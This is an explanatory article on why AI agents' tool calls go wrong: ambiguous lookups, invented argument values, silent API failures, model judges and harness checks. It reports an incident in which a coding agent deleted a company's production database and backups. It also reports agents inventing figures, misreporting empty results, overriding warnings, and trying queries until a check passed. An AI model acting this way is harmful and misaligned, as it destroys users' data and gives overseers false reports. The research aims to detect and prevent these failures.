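In April 2026, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. Ji and colleagues, citing a public incident database, describe the agent as working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. If so, the deletion was a valid request for a real database that the company owned, but the database was in the wrong environment. Leib (2026) reports in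 *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data has since been restored.

### What the lookup lets the agent see

Newer models ask much more reliably, but only if the information available to them shows a need to. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do tasks such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations matched the name equally well, and the cancellation was permanent. The researchers varied only what the search tool revealed about the second reservation. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent canceled one of the reservations or took the equivalent action in 15 other tasks.

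| What the search revealed | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| One record and nothing else | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

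When the count was two, the three newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. Many earlier agents acted on the record in front of them, although most could report the count correctly when asked separately. Among 18 earlier agents that acted reliably when only one record existed, adding "There is only one" to the user's request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the count contradicted that statement.

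The bottom row of the table has a mathematical explanation. Suppose world *w*₁ has one matching record and world *w*₂ has two, and everything the agent can look up gives the same results, with the same probabilities, in both. The agent chooses its first move from the same request, so each possible move has the same probability in both worlds. The results of that move also have the same probabilities, and the argument repeats for every later move. The agent is therefore equally likely to act before asking a question in *w*₁ and *w*₂. A local check that uses only the output has the same limitation, but here the agent itself lacks the evidence.

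A more cautious prompt can't make up for a search result that doesn't show whether other records matched. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to ask whenever a description fits more than one record. When the search returned a count, the instruction cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted in at most a quarter of the runs where the search listed a single matching record, so most of their new questions were unnecessary. Only seven agents became more cautious when several records matched and still acted reliably when only one did. When the search returned one record and nothing else, each agent given the instruction acted at a similar rate whether one record matched or two, with a difference of less than 9 percentage points.

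When an action can be undone, an agent could also act, tell the user about the other record, and reverse the action if necessary. But of 12 earlier agents that acted on a reversible task after seeing a count, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs.

### When the right record is missing

When an agent does its own searching, the intended entity is also often missing from the candidates, as the intended Alex was in the bottom row of the gate example. Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *You Know What I Mean* with 400 real conversations between software developers. Each had originally contained a link to an item on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss changes. The researchers replaced the link with an indirect phrase, such as "a ticket for this", and discarded conversations in which another item fit equally well. An agent then had to find the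 original item with 22 search tools.

The best agent found the right item in 67.0% of cases. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened because the right item never appeared in any search result. When it did appear, the agents chose it 87% to 91% of the time. On a subset of 280 conversations, the best agent's accuracy rose with more searching, from 23.2% with one tool call to 63.9% with six and 73.9% with 16.

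These results mean that a missing record is a bigger problem for a gate than the scores are. If the right record isn't among the candidates, the best wrong one may still have a high score and a large lead over the others. Fuchs and colleagues' task is harder than looking up a customer by name, and the models they tested are no longer the newest, so the exact rates won't carry over to most business tools. But a developer who tests a gate should measure how often the candidate set contains the right record, separately from how often the agent picks it.

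### Moving the check into the lookup

The lookup can also be fixed. *τ*-bench, a public test of customer service agents, has a tool that finds a customer by name and zip code and returns only the first match. In the original tasks, no two customers share both, so the flaw never shows. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on them.

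When the tool returned the other customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. They made most of these changes without questioning the account in any message. The two newest models in this test, which ran 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

The researchers then compared the original tool with three alternatives. The first returned every match, and the second did the same but hid part of each street address. The third, a street check, gave the agent no account until the customer supplied a street that matched one. In the results below, the simulated customer knew their street, and the figures for every tool except the street check are averages over which customer came first.

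| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

With only one customer of that name, agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did not measurably reduce task completion. Partly hiding the street prevented wrong changes nearly as well, but agents often read both options to the customer. They named the other person's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this was possible.

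The two zeros for the street check follow from its design, since a truthful customer can only open their own account. The check would not stop someone who knew another customer's street, so the shop still needs to verify identity. It also works only if the extra detail differs between the records. A street would not distinguish two customers who share a name and a home, nor would a project name distinguish two launch plans for the same project.

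Zhao and colleagues added the second customer artificially, so these rates do not measure how often such collisions happen in real shops. They also surveyed 418 lookup tools, using a language model to read the code. Most of the agent tools that limited their results still returned at least ten, so a collision between two records would be visible. But about two in five of the tools with a limit gave no sign when they left records out, so a search for a common name in a large customer database could still miss the intended person.

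A trace from such a run looks normal because the search returned one customer and the agent used that customer's identifier. Under the sorting procedure, this error is a misleading tool result, since the incomplete list came before the wrong identifier. To find the error, an engineer has to repeat the search without a limit, on the records as they were at the time, and count the matches. If several customers matched and nothing in the conversation distinguished them, the agent guessed, even in runs where it picked the right one.

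## Checking that the values sent are the right ones

An agent that refunds the right order can still refund the wrong amount. Besides identifiers, a call may contain dates, amounts, filters that limit which records come back, modes that set how a tool works, and other optional fields. The table shows five ways a call can end up with a wrong value that passes the schema, with invented examples from the online shop.

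| Route | Request | What the agent sends | What the customer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess fills a gap | "Refund this order" | `late` as the reason | a question about the reason |
| A default stands in for a choice | "Export all my orders" | no limit, so the tool stops at 50 | every order |
| A relative date | "Show last week's orders," on Wednesday, October 7, 2026 | October 1 to 7 | September 28 to October 4 |
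| Unit confusion | "Refund the $62.50," with a tool that counts in cents | 62 | 6250 |
| An added filter | "List my returns" | `completed` as the status | returns of any status |

### Gaps and defaults

Language models copy stated values fairly reliably but often make up values that nobody stated. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested nine open-weight models, each with and without a reasoning mode, on requests for 157 imaging and biomedical tools. The most accurate of these 18 configurations filled in 97.2% of the stated values correctly. The share of calls with at least one invented value ranged from 5.5% to 19.7% across the configurations. These values were usually options, file paths or technical settings that the user had never mentioned.

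A value counted as invented if it did not appear in the request, the schema or the correct call. This rule misses numbers copied from the wrong part of the request. The count may also include invented values that would have made little difference to the analysis.

Another 174 requests left out a required value. The models invented one in up to 62.1% of these cases, and even the most accurate setting did so in 27.6%. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, so the rates may not hold for the largest commercial models.

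Tzanis and Klontzas propose an agent in which the model picks from multiple-choice options instead of writing text. Ordinary code builds the questions from the schema and takes the options from the request and the schema. If the request gives no value for a required field, the program asks the user. In their own tests, agents of this kind correctly reported the missing value in 86.2% to 93.7% of 174 requests. The agents can't invent a value, but in two to six cases per agent, the model filled the gap with one that the user had given for something else.

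*UniACE* (2026), a framework for scoring agents, allows an agent to handle a missing value by asking the user, using a reasonable default or inferring the value correctly from context, but it treats an unexplained assumption about a critical value as an error. Leaving a field out is also a choice, and it can be the wrong one. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes calls that saved temporary data in Redis, a data store, without the optional expiry time, which makes Redis keep the data indefinitely. The call has the right tool, key and content, so only someone who knows that the data was temporary can see the error.

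### Dates and units

To resolve a relative date, an agent must know today's date and interpret the phrase. Current models handle the arithmetic well. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), four of five models answered 69 or 70 of 70 date questions correctly when the prompt gave the date. When the prompt omitted it, those four called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses, while the fifth called it in 1 of 42. Models can still fail at simple conversions. In one case reported in *ProEvent* (2026), Qwen3-32B could not turn a weekday into a date.

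It is harder to check whether an agent has interpreted a relative date correctly. On October 7, "last week" could mean the previous Monday to Sunday or the last seven days, and both readings produce valid dates. Time zones can also cause errors. At 8 p.m. in New York on September 30, it is already October 1 on a server that uses Coordinated Universal Time, so "this month" would select October. If the agent states the exact dates before it acts, the user can catch both kinds of mistake.

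A number in the wrong unit can pass a range check. Suppose the refund tool accepts whole cents from 1 to 50,000. If an agent drops the decimals from $62.50 and sends 62, the customer gets 62 cents. Comparing the amount with the order total would catch a refund that was too large, but it would miss this one because 62 cents is a valid partial refund. Developers can avoid this error by having code convert the units. In Tzanis and Klontzas's design, fixed rules convert the stated value, and the model only decides whether the result belongs in the field.

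### Filters and modes that change the question

An added filter is hard to notice because the result can be accurate for a narrower question. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BioTool*, give the example of a lookup that predicts the effects of genetic variants. A model added a `canonical` flag, which limits the report to one standard version of each gene's transcript. The flag hides effects on other versions that may matter clinically. (A service can also ignore a filter that it received, in which case the call was right and the result is misleading.)

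Choosing the wrong mode can change the question being asked. Gao and colleagues describe a search for similar biological sequences in which the model chose `blastp` instead of `tblastn`. Both are permitted values, but `blastp` compares a protein with other proteins, while `tblastn` compares it with translated DNA.

Agents also guess how a database stores its values. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found queries that were essentially sound except that the model had guessed the filter values without looking at a sample of the column. If the shop stores the status "returned" as `R`, a filter on `returned` matches zero rows and raises no error.

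Sometimes the request doesn't determine the value. One BioTool user asks for pairs of genetic variants in a goat population with "strong linkage", meaning they tend to be inherited together. The reference call sets a threshold of 0.5 on one measure, *r*². A model that Gao and colleagues trained on such queries instead set a threshold of 0.8 on another measure, *D*′. The user mentioned neither, so the agent should at least report the measure and threshold it chose.

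### Four breakdowns of argument errors

Karumuri and colleagues had one model write 337 test scenarios for seven sets of tools, including the calls an agent should make. A second model scored those calls, so the results describe model-written test cases rather than the behavior of agents in use. Among the records with faulty arguments, value accuracy scored lowest in 223, relevance in 44, format in 35, type in 31, completeness in 16 and field names in 11.

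Those counts add up to 360, but only about 227 of the 391 records had imperfect arguments, so some records must be counted more than once. The scoring rules also gave a value score of zero when a required field was missing, so some of the 223 may really be missing fields. Still, value errors were also by far the largest group when a model from another company was the judge. Arguments scored lowest for Git, a system for tracking versions of code, whose tools averaged 11.2 fields, 95% of them optional.

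Gao and colleagues compared calls with reference calls on 1,408 test queries. For GPT-5.1, 35.6% of calls failed. Failed calls with an extra parameter made up 34.9% of the test set, those with a wrong value 28.9%, and those with a missing parameter 5.0%. Nearly every failed call therefore had an extra parameter, and most also had a wrong value.

"Failed" here means the call returned an error or no usable result, so this breakdown mostly describes visible errors. Well-formed errors are among the 64.4% of calls that succeeded. Only 3.5% of all calls returned exactly the reference result, but some of the other successful calls used acceptable alternatives, such as a different threshold for strong linkage, so the gap between the two figures is not an error rate.

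*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,500 requests in Chinese that required a tool. It assigned each failed request to one category. The table shows the three kinds of parameter error as shares of those requests.

| Model | Temporal error | Missing argument | Incorrect value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
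| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Temporal errors were the largest group for every model, perhaps partly because of a strict rule that a date range never matches a single date in the reference call. Temporal errors fell to between 4.1% and 5.0% when Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%.

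GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of parameter errors across all requests, at 17.1%, but it left out a required tool in 33.7% of requests, and those were not counted as having parameter errors. Among the requests where it called every required tool, 25.8% had a parameter error, compared with 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

An earlier study, *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tested four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The researchers collected 600 runs per model, then changed one input at a time. When they removed one detail from the request, the models sent values that departed from the original task in 41.7% to 58.8% of cases. For three of the four models, about 96% to 98% of tool calls still succeeded.

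These agents could not recover the missing detail, so the figures mainly show how often they went ahead without it. Some of the departures are ordinary variation between runs. Changing only the capitalization of field names in the tool results gave departure rates of 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for GPT-4o mini.

An average of the four breakdowns would have no clear meaning, because each percentage or count has a different basis.

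| Study | Cases counted | Basis of comparison | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karumuri and colleagues | model-written calls with faulty arguments | a count, not a percentage | a model judge without a reference call |
| Gao and colleagues | failed calls | all test queries | comparison with a reference call |
| Xu and colleagues | failed requests | requests that required a tool | a model judge with a reference call |
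| Xiong and colleagues | departures from an earlier run | runs with one altered input | comparison with the earlier run |

BioTool's error categories also overlap, so GPT-5.1's three figures add up to 68.8% of the test set, almost twice the share of calls that failed. In BioTool, "missing" covers arguments absent from failed calls, whereas in PluginEval it covers arguments absent from any call to the right tool.

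### When a model judges the values

Labels from a model judge can be systematically wrong. Human reviewers confirmed 88% to 93% of the parameter errors that the PluginEval judge reported, but that judge had a reference call to compare with. A judge without a reference call has to work out the right value itself.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven judges and found that they tend to accept values they can see in the conversation. A correct value may instead come from an earlier tool result, a default in the schema, a change of format or an inference. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On a benchmark where the judges saw the full request and schema, they accepted correct defaults 14.4 to 50.5 percentage points less often than correct values in the conversation. This difference was unjustified,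 because 77% of the defaults in the test were correct, compared with 75% of the visible values.

In another test, Ma and colleagues gave the judge a history that omitted the source of the correct value but still showed a wrong value. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a correct value above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. It fell from 91.9–99.9% to 39.8–49.0%. An engineer who shortens long tool results before passing them to a judge creates the same situation.

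Their remedy is to have a separate model read the whole history without seeing the proposed value, then write down the expected value and its source. With this reference, AUROC on the same test rose to between 98.4% and 99.6%. When the researchers instead started with the proposed value and searched the history for text containing it, they found matches for wrong values too, and three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values.

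A language model that judges a tool call without seeing the user's request can't check whether the values match it. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, uses a language model as a "semantic validator" but gives it only the call and the schema. The validator can reject an interest rate of 5 where the rate should lie between 0 and 1, but not a wrong rate within that range. It is also instructed to accept a value when in doubt.

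### A query that runs and answers another question

In a database query, a wrong value or a missing condition can change the answer without causing an error. Suppose an analyst asks the shop's agent, "Which region's customers spent the most in September? Leave out test accounts." The customer table contains four invented records.

| Customer | Home region | Sales office | Account | September spending |
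|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | North | North | regular | $500 |
| C2 | North | South | regular | $400 |
| C3 | South | South | regular | $600 |
| C4 | South | South | test | $350 |

This query, in the database language SQL, does what the analyst asked:

```sql
SELECT home_region, SUM(september_spending) AS total
FROM customers
WHERE account = 'regular'
GROUP BY home_region
ORDER BY total DESC;
```

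If the agent leaves out the `WHERE` line or groups by `sales_office`, the query still runs.

| Computation | North | South | Top region |
|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | $900 | $600 | North |
| Test account included | $900 | $950 | South |
| Grouped by sales office | $500 | $1,000 | South |

A wrong query can also give the right answer. If the test account had spent $250, including it would bring South to only $850, and North would still come first. The mistake would stay hidden until the test account spent more.

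In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose that the agent write an execution contract before the query, a structured list of the tables, filters, grouping and calculation it intends to use. A program then compares the contract with the query. If the contract excludes test accounts and the query has no such filter, the program can stop the run before the analyst sees an answer.

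In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a public test of writing database queries. For each question, the model wrote one query directly, one after a prose summary of the intended operations, and one after a contract. Of the 300 queries, 249 ran, but only 66 of those returned the right result, and the other 183 (73%) returned a wrong result without an error. The set-up was deliberately simple, and systems built for this test do much better.

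When the model wrote a summary first, 83 queries ran, but only 67 runs passed a check that the summary, the query and the final answer agreed. The check found at least 16 problems in queries that had run successfully. It can't catch a mistake that appears in both the summary and the query. If an agent takes "region" to mean the sales office, it will write that in both, and they will match. The analyst can at least read the summary and notice the wrong field.

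The experiment also used a stronger check, which compared each query's operations with those of a known correct query. Of the 66 queries that returned the right answer, 35 failed this check. Dutta and Moharir warn that the checker sometimes rejects a valid query written in another way, so not all 35 were wrong queries that happened to return the right answer.

Dutta and Moharir's counts imply that queries that passed the check were no more likely to give the right result (31 of 122, or 25%) than queries that ran but failed it (35 of 127, or 28%). The failures they list include missing filters but not filters with a wrong value, which may explain why some wrong answers passed. An engineer can use such a check to find a missing exclusion or a wrong grouping, but still needs an independent calculation to test the total.

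## Checking that a tool's result answers the question asked

An agent can make a sensible tool call and still give the user a wrong answer. Suppose a shop manager asks how many orders came back damaged in September. The right answer is 25, but the agent reports 90. The order service may have ignored the word "damaged" and counted every return, or it may have returned 25 and the agent wrote 90. An engineer has to test the service to find the first fault, and compare the agent's answer with the result in the trace to find the second.

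### Four searches that all succeeded

Agents usually reach outside services through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. When a web API accepts a request, it normally returns the status code 200, meaning success. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four calls to a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. All four returned 200 and no error message.

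| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

The service uses the term `vp` and writes the company-size range 51 to 200 with a comma. An agent could easily guess `vice_president`, which the schema allows because it describes the field only as a string. The search then returns zero people, which looks like a finding that companies of this size have no vice presidents. When the range had a hyphen instead of a comma, the service discarded the filter and returned the same number of people as a search without one. About 82% of those people work at companies outside the requested range.

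Li and colleagues call the first failure a silent empty and the second a silent drop. A silent drop is harder to notice because a long list of real people looks like a successful search, while an empty list may prompt someone to check.

### Comparing three calls

One response can't show whether a filter worked, so Li and colleagues compare three calls that are identical except for that filter:

- *C* leaves the filter out.
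- *A* gives the filter a valid value.
- *B* gives it the variant under test.

The signature of a response, written sig, combines the number of results with the identities of the first five.

| Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The service or a validator rejects *B* | honest error |
| sig(*B*) = sig(*A*) | correct handling of the variant |
| *B* is empty and *A* is not | silent empty |
| sig(*B*) = sig(*C*) | silent drop |
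| Anything else | silent coercion, meaning the service gave the value some other meaning |

For the employee range, *A* returned 28,417 people, while *B* and *C* each returned 160,884. The match between *B* and *C* shows that the filter was dropped.

The comparison works only if *A* and *C* differ. If everyone in the database worked at a company with 51 to 200 employees, a working filter and a dropped one would return the same people. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters because the valid value made no difference. Some services may ignore those parameters, so excluding them could hide cases where a filter was silently dropped. The researchers also sent *C* twice, because live data can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then, two calls later, 3,216,042.

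The verdicts also assume that the variant means the same as the valid value. That holds for `vice_president` and `vp`, but one of the ten kinds of variant was a made-up term, `unspecified_other`. Zero rows is arguably a true answer to a query for that term, although an error would be more useful. An engineer who repeats the test should use variants that an agent might plausibly send. The whole study, including the model calls, cost less than $8.

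### Rules that a program can enforce

Li and colleagues scored 219 variants sent to services from 27 vendors. The outcome depended heavily on whether the rule a variant broke was in the vendor's published schema or only in the written description of the field. The table leaves out variants that the service handled correctly.

| Where the rule appeared | Honest errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
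| In the schema | 111 of 111 | 0 of 111 |
| Only in the description | 17 of 61 | 44 of 61 |

All the calls went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface and checks calls against their schemas. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 honest errors in the top row, before the calls reached the vendors. A developer who calls the same vendors directly, without a validator, might not get those errors. The bottom row shows how vendors handled bad values that no validator could catch. It covers only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, so 44 in 61 is not a failure rate for APIs in general.

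The paper's authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. The results favor putting a validator in front of vendors, which is part of what Monid provides, though the authors argue that the results reflect badly on Monid's vendors and do not flatter Monid. The authors have released an identifier for every call so that others can check the results.

They also audited 2,501 public API descriptions from outside Monid. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any constraint that a program could check, and 7.5% had a list of permitted values. Not all of the other 84.8% are risky, because some fields, such as a person's name, need no list. The audit found that 0.3% of parameters had a list of terms stated only in prose, compared with 2.4% on Monid. However, 40.1% of the API descriptions contained at least one rule of some kind that was missing from the schema.

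A schema also makes errors easier to fix. Monid's rejections named the faulty parameter and listed its permitted values, so an agent could choose one and try again. All 14 rejections from vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

### What agents do with an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary requests, such as finding information security staff at US companies. The description of the department field gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, `executive`. The researchers had picked requests for which the obvious term fails. For instance, the service accepts `hr` but returns nothing for `human_resources`. The models failed on all 88 attempts. They failed on only 9 of 178 attempts for two other fields, whose descriptions listed every accepted term.

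When the researchers put the department terms into the schema as a permitted list, the misses fell to 0 of 89. That means no call failed silently, but a call that avoids a silent failure can still request the wrong thing. The researchers had found the department terms by trial and error, and their list includes `it`, `product` and `research` but nothing that plainly means engineering. Unless the researchers missed a term, a model asked for engineers had to choose a neighboring department, and the user would get real people from the wrong group.

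Li and colleagues observed this kind of substitution at a car-listings vendor. One field's description read "Vehicle condition: used or new", although the service also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When the user asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in 23 of 23 calls. The three-call comparison can't catch this, because `used` is a valid value and the filter works. Listing every accepted value in the schema eliminated these substitutions too. A permitted list therefore works well when it is complete and includes a term for what the user wants.

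To see what the agents would tell users, the researchers let the agents read the results, search again if they chose, and answer. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with zero rows.

| What the agent did | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Tried another value | 12% |
| Recovered a result | 0% |
| Told the user that no such people exist | 41% |
| Told the user so without any qualification | 28% |
| Invented a figure | 12% |

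Li and colleagues count a retry as noticing the failure, which gives the 12% detection rate. Most of the answers expressed some doubt, so agents often suspected a problem without investigating it. Retrying didn't help because the agents tried synonyms. One searched for "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the required value was `it`. Another agent removed the filter and got 42,619,384 rows. Reporting that number as the answer would have turned a silent empty into a silent drop, because the count ignored the filter.

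### Similar failures outside Monid

Other researchers have found silent failures in services unrelated to Monid. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes directly to 15 public APIs used in research. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of molecules and their biological effects, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too large.

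Eleven of the 15 services failed silently in at least one way. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of the 14 that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than the call requested, with no error. The researchers chose the mistakes in the calls, so these results don't measure how often agents send bad calls.

Information can also disappear in the wrapper, the code that connects an agent to an API. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 silent failures by hand. They traced 52 to APIs and 25 to wrappers, and only a few to an agent misinterpreting what it received. The most common problem was missing data. For example, a database of antimicrobial peptides shows the probability of antimicrobial activity on its website, but its API omits it.

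The audit started from conflicts in the tools' documentation and code, which are more likely to expose API and wrapper faults than agent faults. Singh and colleagues therefore call the results illustrative. Their examples still show a gap in the three-call comparison, which tests filters and can't reveal a field the tool never returns. To find a missing field, an engineer has to compare the agent's tool with the original source.

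### Testing a count with more queries

Dip and colleagues test results against invariants, which are relationships that hold whenever a service works correctly. Let *N*(*F*) be the number of records that the service reports for a set of conditions *F*, and let *D* be one more condition. Every record that meets *F* either meets *D* or doesn't, so

*N*(*F* and *D*) + *N*(*F* and not *D*) = *N*(*F*).

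Suppose *F* is "returned in September" and *D* is "damaged". The invented counts below show how the check responds to different faults.

| What the service does | Damaged | Not damaged | All returns | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 25 | 65 | 90 | passes |
| Ignores the damage filter | 90 | 90 | 90 | fails |
| Caps every total at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | fails |
| Counts damaged boxes as damaged goods | 30 | 60 | 90 | passes, although 30 is wrong |
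| Counts correctly, but five returns have no recorded condition | 25 | 60 | 90 | fails, although 25 is right |

The researchers repeat the check for each condition in the query, which takes two extra queries per condition. They also use a value swap, changing the filter's value to test whether the count changes. The swap caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the real APIs had ignored. A simpler parameter check stops any call that uses a parameter not on the API's published list.

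### Who decides what happens to a failed result

A check that finds a bad result doesn't help if the agent reports the result anyway. Dip and colleagues measured this with 36 counting tasks on an artificial catalog of 400 records. The catalog returned only a number, so the agent couldn't inspect the records. The researchers injected six types of fault, each of which repeated on every call.

Without a check, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault and a correct count in 84.9% of runs without one. The faults never cleared, so retrying could not help, and the agent often had no way to get the true count. The 74.0% therefore mainly measures how often agents gave a count instead of saying they could not determine it. In a more realistic test, agents used nine of the real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong in the documentation. They gave wrong counts in 89.8%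 of those runs, but correct counts in 92.1% of runs with correct documentation.

The next comparison varied which part of the pipeline received the evidence and which part acted on it. The harness is the code that runs the agent's tool calls. In four of the set-ups, a second model judged whether the count was trustworthy.

| Treatment of the count | Wrong answers in runs with a fault |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
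| Judge sees only the request and response, and advises the agent | 71.7% |
| Judge sees only the request and response, and the harness blocks suspect counts | 70.8% |
| Judge also sees the extra queries, and advises the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge also sees the extra queries, and the harness blocks suspect counts | 6.1% |
| Harness runs the check and warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Harness warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
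| Harness runs the check and withholds failed counts | 1.7% |

Blocking achieved almost nothing without the extra queries, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. The queries also had almost no effect when the agent could overrule them. After a warning from an earlier version of the check, agents still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of runs. They had not simply overlooked the warning, since their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

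Telling agents they could decline to give a number helped much more than the warning alone, which suggests that many agents treat a number as required unless told otherwise. But the effect varied by model, with between 0% and 59% of answers still wrong. Withholding the count left at most 3.7% of answers wrong for any of the seven models.

Withholding a failed count means the agent doesn't decide whether to use it. When a count fails the check, the harness repeats the call once. If the new count also fails, the harness removes the number from the response before the agent reads it. It also rejects a final answer that doesn't come from a checked query. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

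Hiding the failed count from the agent is an important part of the check. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of those cases, the agent had tried different queries until one passed, then reported that query's count, which was consistent but answered a different question.

Three GPT-5.6 models showed that greater capability does not remove the problem.

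| Model | No check | Warning | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 1.4% |

When the researchers told these three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But accuracy on tasks without a fault also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly declined to answer. When the harness ran the check instead, the models answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly.

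### What withholding costs

Withholding mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In the runs with a fault, the open-weight models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because an ignored condition sometimes makes no difference to the count. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *λ*. Withholding is then better when

2.4 − 1.7*λ* > 16.4 − 74.0*λ*,

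which means *λ* must be more than about 0.19. Few uses of a count would fail that condition.

The advantage shrinks for faults that the check was not designed to find. Dip and colleagues wrote six more types of fault after they had finalized the method, then ran the harness without a model. Withholding cut wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%, so *λ* would have to be more than about 0.54 for withholding to be worthwhile. A harness that tried to repair failed counts did much worse on these faults, releasing a wrong count marked as verified in 49 of 216 tasks.

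Results were better on the real APIs because the agent could correct its call. The full set of checks cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The parameter check alone did just as well. It rejected the misnamed filter and listed the allowed parameters, and the agent usually rewrote the query. This is the obvious check to add first because it needs no extra queries.

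The parameter check can't detect a filter inside a search string or a bad value in a valid parameter. In one test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, and the service silently ignored the dates. With only the parameter check, every answer was wrong. With the value swap added, 20.0% of agents gave a wrong count, only 2.9% gave the correct one, and the rest gave none.

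Sending every call twice is no substitute for the count check. It worked well on another benchmark when the fault cleared after one or two calls, but it did not help with the real APIs, which ignored the same filter each time. It also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run on average. If a service is wrong in the same way on every query, no test that relies only on the service's answers will work, and an engineer would need a second source. When the researchers built such a service, the count check caught at most 2.8% of its wrong answers.

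### When the agent ignores a sound result

An agent can also receive the right answer and fail to use it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool for 750 of them and no tool for the other 250. When a tool is needed, it returns a value chosen to contradict what the model probably learned in training. In one example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83, while the training data suggests about $180, so an answer near $180 shows that the model did not use the result.

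Soni assigned each failure to one of these categories, apart from wrong answers to questions that needed no tool:

- Tool-Skip: the model needed a tool but made no valid call.
- Result-Ignore: it called the tool, but its answer did not reflect the result.
- Output-Fabrication: it called the tool, then added specific details that the tool had not returned, such as a date or a citation.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use: it called a tool for a question that needed none.

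A fixed rule and two language models labeled each answer by majority vote. These are the results for seven of the 19 models on the questions that needed a tool.

| Model | Correct use | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
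| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
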